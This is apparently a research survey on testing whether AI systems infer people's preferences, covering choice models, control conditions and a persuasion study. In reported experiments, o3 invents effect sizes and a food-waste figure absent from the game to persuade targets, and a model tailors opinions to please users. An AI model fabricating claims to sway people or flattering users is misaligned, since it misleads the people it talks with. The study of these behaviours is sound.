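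Conventions that models learn among themselves can work with people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe pictures in games with another model. The training favoured the shortest description that succeeded. They tested the model with human listeners on pictures it had not seen in training. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by 16%. Training for success alone made messages longer as the game went on, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand. Testing with new partners and new pictures let the researchers rule out a code that only the two models understood.

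Testing players on new options can also reveal a code that works only for familiar cases. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), people and language models learned invented words such as "watopo" for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. After using the words in a reference game, the players had to name all 27 possible combinations, including 12 they had not seen. A player who had memorised a separate name for each picture would have to guess at those 12, unless the words had parts for shape and colour that the player could recombine. A flight experiment can similarly hold back some combinations of airline, price and departure time for testing.

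Bouchacourt and Baroni's noise test has a counterpart for preferences, in which the experimenter ignores θ in some games and picks the target flight at random. If the assistant finds random targets as easily as preferred ones, its score in the reference game is evidence only that it can follow a description.

The experimenter can change the vocabulary by renaming the airlines on both players' screens or forbidding words the speaker has already used. A traveller who always wrote "the JetBlue one" now has to mention the departure time or the legroom. An assistant that has learned the traveller's preference weights can use them to interpret the new wording, but one that has only learned to match the old phrase to a flight will struggle.

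A private code that outsiders can't read can still convey a real preference. Two programs could agree on a symbol for each set of preference weights, and the assistant would then correctly predict the traveller's choices from new sets of options without any messages. The assistant would pass the test that Lin and colleagues used but fail if a person took the traveller's place. An experimenter who wants to know whether an AI can learn what people value therefore needs to test it both on choices made without messages and with new human partners.

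## Choosing options and questions that separate a preference from surface cues

Testing an AI on choices made without messages helps only if the AI can't pass by following a surface cue such as a low price. So the experimenter has to find sets of flights in which different features favor different options, both for the evidence the AI learns from and for the test.

### What a single choice rules out

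A traveller who picks flight a over flight b, and who picks what they want, shows only that

θ·(φ(a) − φ(b)) > 0.

Features on which the two flights agree cancel out, so the choice gives no information about their weights. With two features, every possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, and each choice rules out the points on one side of a straight line through the origin. After several different choices, the remaining points form a wedge. Further choices can make the wedge narrower but not shorter, because if θ fits the choices, so does any positive multiple of θ. An experimenter should therefore compare the ratios between weights and ignore their absolute size.

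Suppose a traveller pays $100 extra to avoid a stop but refuses to pay $200. Avoiding a stop is then worth between $100 and $200 to this traveller, so its weight is between 100 and 200 times the weight on saving a dollar. An offer at $150 would halve that range. If the traveller is consistent, ten offers at $50 would add no information.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many choices an experiment collects. Suppose the nonstop flight in every pair is also $100 cheaper. Each time a traveller picks it, the choice shows only that s + 100p > 0, where s is the value they place on flying nonstop and p is the value they place on each dollar saved. This is true of a traveller who cares only about stops, one who cares only about price, and one who enjoys a stopover but likes saving $100 more.

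### A 90% score for the wrong rule

Now suppose the traveller cares only about stops, and the experimenter tests an AI on 100 pairs of flights. In 90 of the pairs, the cheaper flight is also the nonstop one. In the other ten, the nonstop flight costs more. An AI that always picks the cheaper flight gets 90% of the pairs right but all ten conflicting pairs wrong. The table compares it with an AI that has learned to avoid stops but chooses wrongly a fifth of the time.

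| AI | 90 pairs where price and stops agree | 10 pairs where they conflict | All 100 pairs | If half the pairs conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the cheaper flight | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Avoids stops, with some slips | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The AI that has learned nothing about the traveller scores ten points higher overall. The simplest remedy is to set price and number of stops independently, so that they conflict in about half the pairs. This produces some odd flights, since airlines usually charge more for a nonstop, but keeping the market's correlation would make it harder to tell whether price or stops determined a choice.

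The conflicts should also vary in size. If the traveller would pay up to $150 to avoid a stop, they would choose the nonstop flight when it costs $100 more but not when it costs $200 more. An AI that has inferred only that the traveller dislikes stops will get the second case wrong.

Whatever the mix, the experimenter should include more than ten conflicting pairs and report the score on them separately. An AI that guesses at random has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more out of ten right, so a score of eight would be weak evidence.

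Position and labels can also be surface cues. If the better flight usually comes first, or is usually labeled "Option A", an AI can score well by always choosing that position or label. If each pair appears in both orders, with labels assigned at random, an AI that always picks the first flight will score exactly 50%.

The flights in the test should also follow a different pattern from the flights in the evidence. If nonstop flights were mostly cheap in the evidence, they can be mostly expensive in the test. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly suggests that acting on an inferred reward function in a different environment should still lead to the behaviour the person wants. But the evidence must contain at least a few choices that separate price from stops, or nobody could pass the test. An experimenter can check this by calculating what an ideal observer would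 infer from the evidence.

Finally, the participants should include people with unusual preferences, so that an AI can't do well by assuming typical tastes. Experimenters who assign preferences can rule this out completely by matching each traveller, with weights θ, to another with weights −θ. The two travellers want different flights in every pair of flights. An AI that ignores the evidence predicts the same choice for both, so it is right about exactly one of them and averages 50%. Experimenters who study people's own preferences can't do this, but they can report results for people with unusual tastes separately.

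### What a choice means depends on how people choose

So far the traveller has always picked what they wanted. Real people are less consistent, so researchers usually assume that a person picks a over b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(a) − r(b)))).

This is the Boltzmann or Bradley–Terry model. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If a is better by one unit, the person picks it 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and half the time when β is 0. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether someone cares a lot or is just consistent. Researchers usually fix one β for all the data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β so that a comparison counts for less when bias is likely to have distorted it.

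The formula also doesn't specify what r measures when the options unfold over time. Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination and each step costs $1. One video clip shows the van taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away, so the van spends $2 in each. If people judge a clip by the total reward within it, called its partial return, they should be indifferent. If they judge it by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible driving, they should prefer the first clip. Its regret is $0, while the second clip's is $4, because the van spends $2 moving away and will need another $2 to return to where it started. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

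Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared the partial return and regret models using a preference they already knew. They taught online workers a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the cost of each step. The workers then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 50 participants and 1,812 preferences remained. The average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These errors mean the models gave the participants' actual answers a typical probability of about 54% and 57%. Regret described the preferences better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

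An analyst who uses the wrong model of preferences can mistake a means for an end. If people prefer the van that approaches its destination, an analyst who assumes that preferences reflect partial return will conclude that people value the roads near the destination for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the same confusion in everyday choices, such as picking a car partly for how well it will age.

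Knox and colleagues call a model of choice identifiable if unlimited choices made according to it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model is not always identifiable. For example, between clips of equal length, partial return predicts the same preferences whether each step costs $1 or earns $1, even though the van should hurry to its destination if steps cost money and never arrive if they earn it.

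Their choice of clips also affected the results. They collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the model had learned rewards that led to worse driving than random moves. With all the data, both models led to nearly perfect driving, but with less data the regret model did so more often.

For a one-off choice between flights, the two models largely agree, but only if the description covers everything that follows from the choice. A traveller may reject a late flight because they would miss the last train home, and an AI will then conclude that they dislike late flights. The experimenter should either state such consequences or tell participants there are none.

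### Differences that people fail to notice

Suppose that two flights differ by $80 once baggage is included, but the baggage fee appears in small print. If few travellers notice it, they will choose each flight about half the time, and the standard formula will imply that they don't care about $80. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one option are

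η + β × (difference in value),

where β now measures attention and can vary from pair to pair, and η is a tendency to favour an option for its position, format or familiarity. An even split can mean that the difference is zero or that β is zero. More answers to the same question won't settle which.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. In each pair, most people correctly choose the more valuable option. But the gap between B and C is easy to see, so the log odds of a correct choice are five times as high for that pair as for the other two. The standard method fits one score per option to all three results, and those scores rank B above A.

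Response times can help show how strongly someone prefers an option. Xing analysed 31,854 decisions by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, whereas a single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. The task tested eyesight rather than preference, so response times may be harder to interpret when people choose between flights, but recording them takes little effort. Experimenters should also show every feature equally prominently and ask afterwards whether participants noticed the ones that mattered.

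### Separating preferences from mistakes

A traveller who always books nonstop flights may dislike stops and choose well, love stops and always choose the opposite of what they want, or value nothing and book nonstop out of habit. The second explanation is absurd, but all three predict the same bookings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

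Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between a sensible account of a person's behavior and an absurd one that reverses both the reward and the planner. The two are about equally simple, because the reversal adds almost nothing to the length of a computer program that describes the reward and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that blind habit is a simpler explanation than either, since a realistic account has to spell out all of a person's biases.

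A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, calls such explanations "prediction-identical". An AI could adopt any of them and get the same score on held-out choices, but its choice of explanation would affect what it did if it acted for the traveller and tried to correct the traveller's supposed mistakes. Success on held-out choices is therefore good evidence that an AI can predict a person, but to conclude that it knows what the person wants, we must also assume that people mostly choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and they think people share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

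Experiments with assigned preferences already rely on an assumption, Smith's condition that participants prefer more money to less, which rules out the traveller who always chooses the opposite of what they want. Because the experimenter knows the reward, any departure from the best choice reveals something about how the participant plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested a way to use this in simulation. A program first learned how an artificial agent planned in tasks with known rewards, then inferred the agent's rewards in other tasks. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that imitated the agent's planning was so imprecise that its errors outweighed the gain from learning the bias. The method also requires people to have the same biases in both kinds of task, which Shah and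 colleagues consider a strong assumption. For example, someone who chooses carefully for assigned payments may book their own flights carelessly.

Modelling people's biases correctly can make their preferences much easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic or biased in other ways. Treating them as merely inconsistent sometimes led to worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour. With the correct model, though, several biases made preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In one example, a far-sighted driver merges at the same point whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake and so reveals the preference. The researchers knew each simulated bias exactly, which nobody does with real participants.

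Another approach is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed participants the regret or partial return of each clip, trained them to use one of these measures, or changed only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought answers close to the intended model, while changing the wording had weaker effects. When participants were trained in one setting and tested in another, the training did not carry over for one of the models, possibly because it was too tiring. A study of inference can use the simpler ideas, such as asking "Which flight would you book?" instead of "Which flight is better?" Training people to follow a formula is riskier, because the AI may then learn the formula instead of their preferences.

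Participants also need practice before their choices count. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses people who are still learning to choose well and assumes only that the average amount by which their choices fall short of the best ones eventually shrinks to zero. Under that assumption, an observer can infer which action they like best in each situation but, in general, not how they rank the others. An observer can infer more under stronger assumptions, such as the Boltzmann model.

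### Calculating what a question is worth

With a model of choice in place, an experimenter or an AI can calculate how informative a question will be before asking it. Uncertainty about θ is measured by its entropy, H, in bits. Four equally likely possibilities make two bits, and each halving removes one. The expected information gain of a question is

H(θ) − the average of H(θ | answer) over the possible answers.

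Suppose the AI thinks avoiding a stop is equally likely to be worth $50, $100, $150 or $200 to the traveller. It can ask whether the traveller would pay a certain amount extra for a nonstop flight.

| Extra price | Values that imply "yes" | Gain from a reliable answer | Gain if the answer is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | All four | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| $75 | $100, $150, $200 | 0.81 bits | 0.21 bits |
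| $125 | $150, $200 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |

At $125, either answer leaves two possibilities, so uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. At $75, the answer is "yes" three times in four, which leaves three possibilities (1.58 bits). A "no" leaves only one (0 bits). The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. Unreliable answers reduce both gains by about three quarters.

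The answer to a question can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing about a preference. If the traveller hasn't noticed the baggage fee, both answers are equally likely whatever their preference, so the information gain is zero. An AI that wrongly assumes the traveller has noticed the fee will calculate a large gain and keep asking about it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used information gain to choose questions that would correct what a robot had learned from poor demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from people. The robot may also learn to give weight to an irrelevant feature, such as the distance to an apple. Merker and colleagues sorted the features into those the teacher had demonstrated well, those the teacher had neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot kept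 its estimated weights for the first group, discarded those for the second, and set those for the third close to zero. As a result, the questions chosen for information gain compared movements that differed in the neglected features.

In simulations, the movements the robot ranked highest were on average 13.0% better than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, judged by the true weights. The largest advantage in any setup was 30.8%. Merker and colleagues then gave 12 people four known objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, and had them answer ten questions in each of two tasks under each of four conditions. The robot recovered the objectives better when it used the corrected starting point, and also when it told people which feature it was unsure about. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. However,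 the researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify them itself.

When people are told to focus on one feature, their answers don't show how to weigh it against the others. For this reason, in simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance rose over the first few questions and then fell. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the feature the robot had named. If an experimenter asks travellers to "focus on the stops", their answers will show whether they dislike stops but not how much they would pay to avoid one.

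The most informative next question may not begin the best series of questions. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a program that searches several questions ahead for the series that should most reduce the variance of its estimates. The program outperformed simpler methods in computational tests on real and synthetic datasets, without live participants. Despite the paper's title, the method assumes that preferences stay the same, so it can't allow for people who form a preference while answering.

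### When an answer would not change the decision

People tire of questions, so in *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an assistant ask one only when the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of answering. The value of a question is the expected benefit of deciding after the answer minus that of deciding now.

For the traveller in the earlier example, avoiding a stop may be worth $50, $100, $150 or $200. If today's nonstop flight costs $90 extra, booking it now would gain the traveller $35 on average. If the assistant first asks whether the traveller would pay $125 extra, a "yes" leads to the nonstop flight and an average gain of $85, while a "no" leads to the cheaper flight and no gain. The average gain is then $42.50, so asking is worth $7.50 more than booking immediately. Asking about $75 instead raises the average gain to $45, so that question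 is worth $10. The $75 question reveals less about the traveller than the $125 question but is more useful for today's booking. If answering any question annoys the traveller as much as losing $12, the assistant should book the nonstop flight without asking.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping online. The flight task used Lin and colleagues' eight features and gave the assistant five past choices before a new one. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each condition. It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In the combined animal and medical task, Gemini scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty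 of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and with 0.20 it scored −0.96, when it could have scored zero by asking nothing. The method may have asked too many questions because it relies on the model's own estimates of what the user wants, which were poorly calibrated for the medical cases.

An assistant that asks only questions useful for the current booking can choose the right flight and still learn little about the traveller's preferences. If today's nonstop flight costs only $40 extra, booking it is the right choice under all four values the traveller might place on a nonstop, so the assistant has no reason to ask anything. When the next nonstop costs $125 extra, it has to guess. An experimenter comparing how well assistants infer preferences should therefore give them all the same answers to learn from, and let them choose their own questions in a separate condition.

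## Control conditions that detect success without inference

A control condition is a version of an experiment that changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Letting two assistants learn from the same answers is one example. Well-chosen options stop an AI from passing a test by always picking the cheapest flight, but it may still pass by guessing what most travellers, or travellers of a certain age, want without using anything this traveller wrote. Controls can expose such guessing and help explain why an AI failed.

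### Removing the person's messages

The simplest control is to hide everything the traveller wrote and have the AI choose from the same flights. This gives the no-information baseline, which was already 65% in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

Even a lot of evidence about a person may not improve an AI's predictions. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 scored 40.0% when it predicted their answers from the full transcripts and 39.2% when it knew nothing about them. Predicting that each participant would choose the most common answer among the others would have scored 40.7%. Experimenters should report this majority score as well as the no-information score, because an AI with a poor idea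 of what most people want could improve just by learning what the participants are like in general.

The baseline is harder to measure when researchers have trained the AI on people's records. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to categorize news articles using other articles linked to the same user. It was right 79.4% of the time with the user's history and 74.5% when the researchers removed the history for the test. But this model had never learned to work without a history, and one trained without any histories was right 77.1% of the time. Compared with that model, having the history improved accuracy by only 2.3 points, about half the 4.9-point difference in the first comparison.

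Experimenters can also use this control to choose test items. Before testing its own system, *PRIME*, a 2025 study of personalised models, ran two small language models ten times on each question without any user history, to find questions that can't be answered from common sense or popularity.

### Substituting another person's messages

Messages from any traveller might help an AI predict a particular traveller's choices by showing it that people care about legroom and stops. To test whether the AI uses what that particular traveller wrote, the experimenter can replace those messages with another traveller's and still score the AI against the original traveller's choices.

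Replacing a user's history with a random user's changes too much. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, this lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the random history also tended to cover different topics. A similar user's history lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and an artificial history, assembled from other users' articles to match the original in category and wording, lowered it by only 0.9 points. With the random history, the model also did 7.9 points worse than the one trained without histories, so misleading evidence caused much of the drop.

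The model may also have recognised users from its training. A user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users the model had trained on, but by 0.65 points for new users, which is not distinguishable from zero. Experimenters should therefore test on people who were not in the training data. They should also test whether their method of matching users could itself create an apparent effect, as *Less Is Personal* (2026) does.

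In a study of preferences, the best replacement is someone who talks about the same features but wants the opposite. The pairs of travellers with weights θ and −θ fit this well. If one wrote that they would pay extra for legroom, the other might have written that they would give up legroom to save money. An AI that follows the replacement's messages should do worse on the original traveller's choices than it would with no messages.

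*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on cases in which a model had tailored its opinions to please the user. Reversing the preference in the user's profile reversed 94.8% of the responses. The model was clearly using the profile, but it had little to infer because the profile stated the preference outright.

### Separating asking, interpreting and choosing

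An assistant that picks the wrong flight may have asked the wrong questions, misread the answers, or failed to work out which flight fits what it learned. The experimenter can test for the last problem by giving the assistant the user's preference weights θ. If it still picks the wrong flights, its earlier errors are weak evidence that it inferred the preferences poorly.

To test question-asking separately from the interpretation of answers, the experimenter can save each assistant's conversations and have every assistant make predictions from all of them. If assistants A and B both score 70% using A's conversations and 50% using B's, they interpret answers equally well, but A asks better questions.

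In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used saved transcripts of 160 negotiations between language models, in which each side had hidden priorities across five issues. They asked a model to name one side's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time when addressed as the other negotiator and 53.8% when addressed as an outsider, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The same model answered every question, regardless of which model had negotiated, so the comparison is a better test of how a model reads a transcript than of whether taking part in the negotiation helps.

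Li and colleagues also changed the outsider's own priorities without changing the transcript. The model was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched those it had to infer, and 51.6% when they were reversed. It apparently filled gaps in the evidence with its own priorities. An assistant with a sales target might similarly seem perceptive with customers who happen to want what it sells. Experimenters can check for this by varying the assistant's instructions while keeping the evidence fixed.

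To locate the problem, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the transcripts for 453 of GPT-5's wrong predictions. In 85% of cases, it found nothing that favoured the person's actual answer over the alternatives, which suggests that the interviewer had asked the wrong questions. But Claude had been given the answers, which can influence what looks like evidence. In a second audit, it was given only the transcripts and the questions, and it found relevant evidence in 52% of cases. GPT-5 was about as accurate in those cases (43%) as in the rest (41%), and the evidence favoured the person's own answer only 35% of the time. The second audit therefore supports the same conclusion more convincingly. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, so they contained information about the participants, but not the kind that would predict their decisions.

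### Changing only the demographic details

An AI might also use stereotypes, such as assuming that older travellers dislike early flights. To test for this, the experimenter changes the traveller's stated age, name or occupation and keeps the messages and flights the same. If the messages make the preference clear, the predictions shouldn't change. The experimenter should count changes in individual predictions, because a stereotype may help with some travellers and hurt with others, leaving average accuracy the same. Running the unchanged version twice also helps, since many models give different answers to identical prompts.

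The result can depend on how the AI learns about the person's background. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, explicit statements and conversations written by people. Conclusions about differences between groups varied with the type of cue, and very explicit cues may exaggerate the effect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group changed the AI's answers by different amounts. Experimenters should therefore test several types of cue.

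Writing style can also be a cue. *DAIQ* (2025) notes that most tests use overt labels, and it instead tests for different treatment based on language alone. But rewriting a traveller's messages may change the evidence about what they want. Li and colleagues rewrote a negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone, kept the offers identical, and checked that the numbers in the text had not changed. The model named the top priority correctly 52.5% of the time with the firm version and 47.2% with the soft one. Calling the negotiator senior or junior did not affect accuracy, although the researchers caution that age, race or gender might.

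A person's background and earlier conversations often suggest the same preferences, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the AI. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) varies the two independently across 13 conditions, some of which pair a profile with a conversation that doesn't match it.

### Reading the controls together

Suppose five AIs choose from sets of three flights after talking to a traveller. They also see a profile with the traveller's age and occupation, which changes only in the last condition. These hypothetical scores show the share of the original traveller's choices that each AI predicts:

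| What the AI does | Ordinary test | No messages | Opposite traveller's messages | Weights revealed | Skilled interviewer's transcript | Changed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the preference | 75% | 45% | 25% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Guesses from the profile | 60% | 60% | 60% | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| Asks poor questions | 50% | 45% | 41% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Misreads the answers | 50% | 45% | 44% | 85% | 51% | 50% |
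| Chooses poorly | 50% | 45% | 41% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

The AI that guesses from the traveller's profile comes second on the ordinary test. But it does just as well without any messages, and changing the profile lowers its score by 20 points. The AI that infers the preference from the messages falls below its baseline when it receives messages from a traveller with the opposite preference, because it relies on them.

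Three AIs each score 50%, but one asks poor questions, one infers poorly from the answers, and one chooses poorly even when it knows the person's preferences. Revealing the preference weights raises the first two to 85% but doesn't help the third. Of the first two, only the one that asks poor questions improves when given a skilled interviewer's transcript.

Real AIs will often have several of these weaknesses at once. Small differences between conditions may also be due to chance, since a score of 50% on 100 choices has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Using the same travellers and flights in every condition makes the comparisons more precise.

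### Persuading a bot that has to be asked

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that compare hidden and revealed values. They test whether an AI can work out what someone knows and wants and use this to change the person's mind. In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one particular policy proposal out of three. In one scenario, each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of these.

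That makes nine facts about the proposals. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. Moore and colleagues randomly picked 100 sets of payoffs, all with the same structure. The target starts out preferring the wrong proposal, switches to the persuader's after learning two particular facts, and switches to a third proposal after learning everything. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

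(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would spoil the argument, and the second is the chance of then including both facts the target needs. The probability peaks at 7.5% when n is 6.

The persuader sees what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, but has to find this out in the hidden condition. The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better for it. Later targets were people, first with assigned values and then with their own. The AI persuader was OpenAI's 2025 model o3.

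| Target | Persuader | Success with values hidden | Success with values revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

o3 could usually pick the right facts to disclose when it knew the bot's values. When those values were hidden, it asked about the bot's knowledge or values 4.7 times per game and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 times and disclosed 2.5 facts. Disclosing five or six facts at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so o3 did roughly as well as it would have by ignoring the bot's answers.

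In one failed game, o3 spent three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up development and increase public trust, and only then asked about the bot's values. The bot disliked both effects. o3 then made up sizes for the effects and calculated that its proposal was still best, but this did not sway the bot. In another game, a successful human persuader asked "what do you like and dislike" in the second message.

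People did no better when they could see the bot's values, so their main difficulty may have been deciding which facts to disclose. The bot states its values when asked, so the hidden condition requires little inference and mainly tests whether a persuader asks in time and uses the answers. o3's low score in that condition therefore doesn't prove that it can't infer preferences.

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. In it, o1-preview, a 2024 model, persuaded the bot in about 20% of hidden games. Success rose to 60% when the model saw an example of a successful game, and to 80% when it had to choose each turn between asking and disclosing. The latter is close to its 78% in the revealed condition, although each variant had only 20 games. A hint that it could ask about preferences did not help.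 Some older models asked more questions in these variants but still failed.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have struggled with planning, memory or such an unhelpful partner. The bot also relied on GPT-4o to recognise questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that contained disclosures. These errors add noise, but they probably can't explain o3's failure, since o3 did well in the revealed condition with the same software.

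No one appears to have published a repeat of the hidden condition with a model newer than o3. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 outperformed the human participants, completing about 80% of tasks that required moving characters and objects between rooms to give the characters particular beliefs. But those tasks involved no hidden preferences, so they are closer to the revealed condition. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate phones, the assistants phrased their questions almost perfectly but often failed to recognise when they needed to ask.

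### Why o3 persuaded people

In the second experiment, people played the bot's part with assigned values and could earn $1 for making the best choice. When those values were hidden, o3 asked people about their knowledge or values 0.4 times per game but succeeded 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that, after the same conversations, the bot would have agreed with o3 in only 2% of these games and in 17% of the games with revealed values.

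Judged by their assigned values, the targets chose as well as the bot would have in 81% of games and better in the other 19%, so they weren't simply making mistakes. Some games had an option that suited both players better than the target's first choice. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its earlier favourite, while a person could agree with the persuader without losing anything. People also volunteered information that the bot would have withheld.

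o3 brought in new arguments as well. In a game about school meals, it told a target that extra menu options would waste 15–20% of the food, though the game's only attributes were the school budget, student choice and animal welfare. Such an argument can work without the persuader knowing anything about the target's values. o3's success with people is therefore good evidence that it is persuasive and weak evidence that it inferred what they wanted.

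### The 224 excluded games

The third experiment used people's own values. Targets said in a survey whether they would like each attribute to increase or decrease, and the software looked for a game that matched their answers. Moore and colleagues excluded 224 of the 370 completed games because the target's first choice, made before any conversation, was not the proposal their survey answers favoured.

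The survey predicted the first choice in only 39% of games, compared with 33% for random guessing among three proposals. In the second experiment, assigned values matched 50% of first choices. If the survey mismeasured what people wanted, persuaders in the revealed condition often saw the wrong preferences.

The exclusions were also uneven, removing 75% of o3's games and 49% of those with human persuaders. Persuasion can't explain the gap, because targets made these first choices before talking to anyone, but the gap makes the remaining groups less comparable. o3's 94% success rate comes from 17 wins in 18 games.

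Moore and colleagues repeated their analysis with the excluded games added back. Their estimates, converted into percentages, imply that o3 succeeded in about 75% of hidden games and 85% of revealed ones, compared with 56% and 57% for human persuaders. In this analysis, revealing the target's values adds about ten points to o3's success rate, down from 51 in the original, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. o3's lead over people remains in the revealed condition and becomes significant in the hidden one. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that o3 is persuasive than to the claim that it benefits from knowing people's values.

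Including every game could also count prior agreement as persuasion. All the targets in the original analysis were supposed to start out opposed to the persuader, but some of the excluded ones may already have favoured the persuader's proposal. A better analysis would keep everyone who initially chose a different proposal, whatever the survey predicted, and count how many switched.

The paper's claims have become more cautious since its first version. Moore, Overmark and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 abstract that language models beat human persuaders "across all conditions". The current abstract specifies that the advantage was significant when values were revealed.

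### Control and realism

Moore and colleagues designed the three experiments to become gradually more realistic and less controlled. It is clear why a persuader succeeds with the bot, but real people don't behave like it. Using people with their own values is realistic, though it makes success harder to interpret because they can be persuaded for many reasons. The researchers conclude that people understand how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations, but they concede that other mechanisms could also explain the results.

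A bigger objection is that replacing the bot with a person changes several things at once. People volunteer information, break ties differently and respond to rhetoric, so the jump from 6% to 51% can't be attributed to any one of these. Experimenters could change the bot one step at a time, first letting it volunteer its values, then letting it agree when two proposals are tied. They could also give o3 the questions and answers from a successful human persuader's game and let it take over before anyone discloses a fact.

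An experiment can keep a realistic persuasion task and measure inference separately. After each conversation, the experimenter can ask the persuader to predict the target's choices among proposals they didn't discuss. A persuader who won by rhetoric alone would predict these choices no better than one who had never spoken to the target.

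## Artifacts in dialogues collected from crowd workers

Asking an AI for predictions after a conversation shows what it learned there, but that matters only if the conversation resembles what people say outside the experiment. Many research dialogues come from crowd workers, who do short online jobs for small payments. Their messages contain artifacts, which are regularities caused by the collection method. For example, if workers playing travellers copy "no early flights" from their instructions, an AI can succeed by matching that wording, but real travellers haven't seen those instructions.

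### Films the pair had already discussed

ReDial, a set of 11,348 conversations about films, is the most widely used dataset for testing recommendation through conversation. In each conversation, one worker describes their tastes and another suggests films. Researchers show a program the conversation up to one of the recommender's turns and have it predict which film the recommender will mention. They usually count every film mentioned in that turn as correct, even if the pair had already been discussing it.

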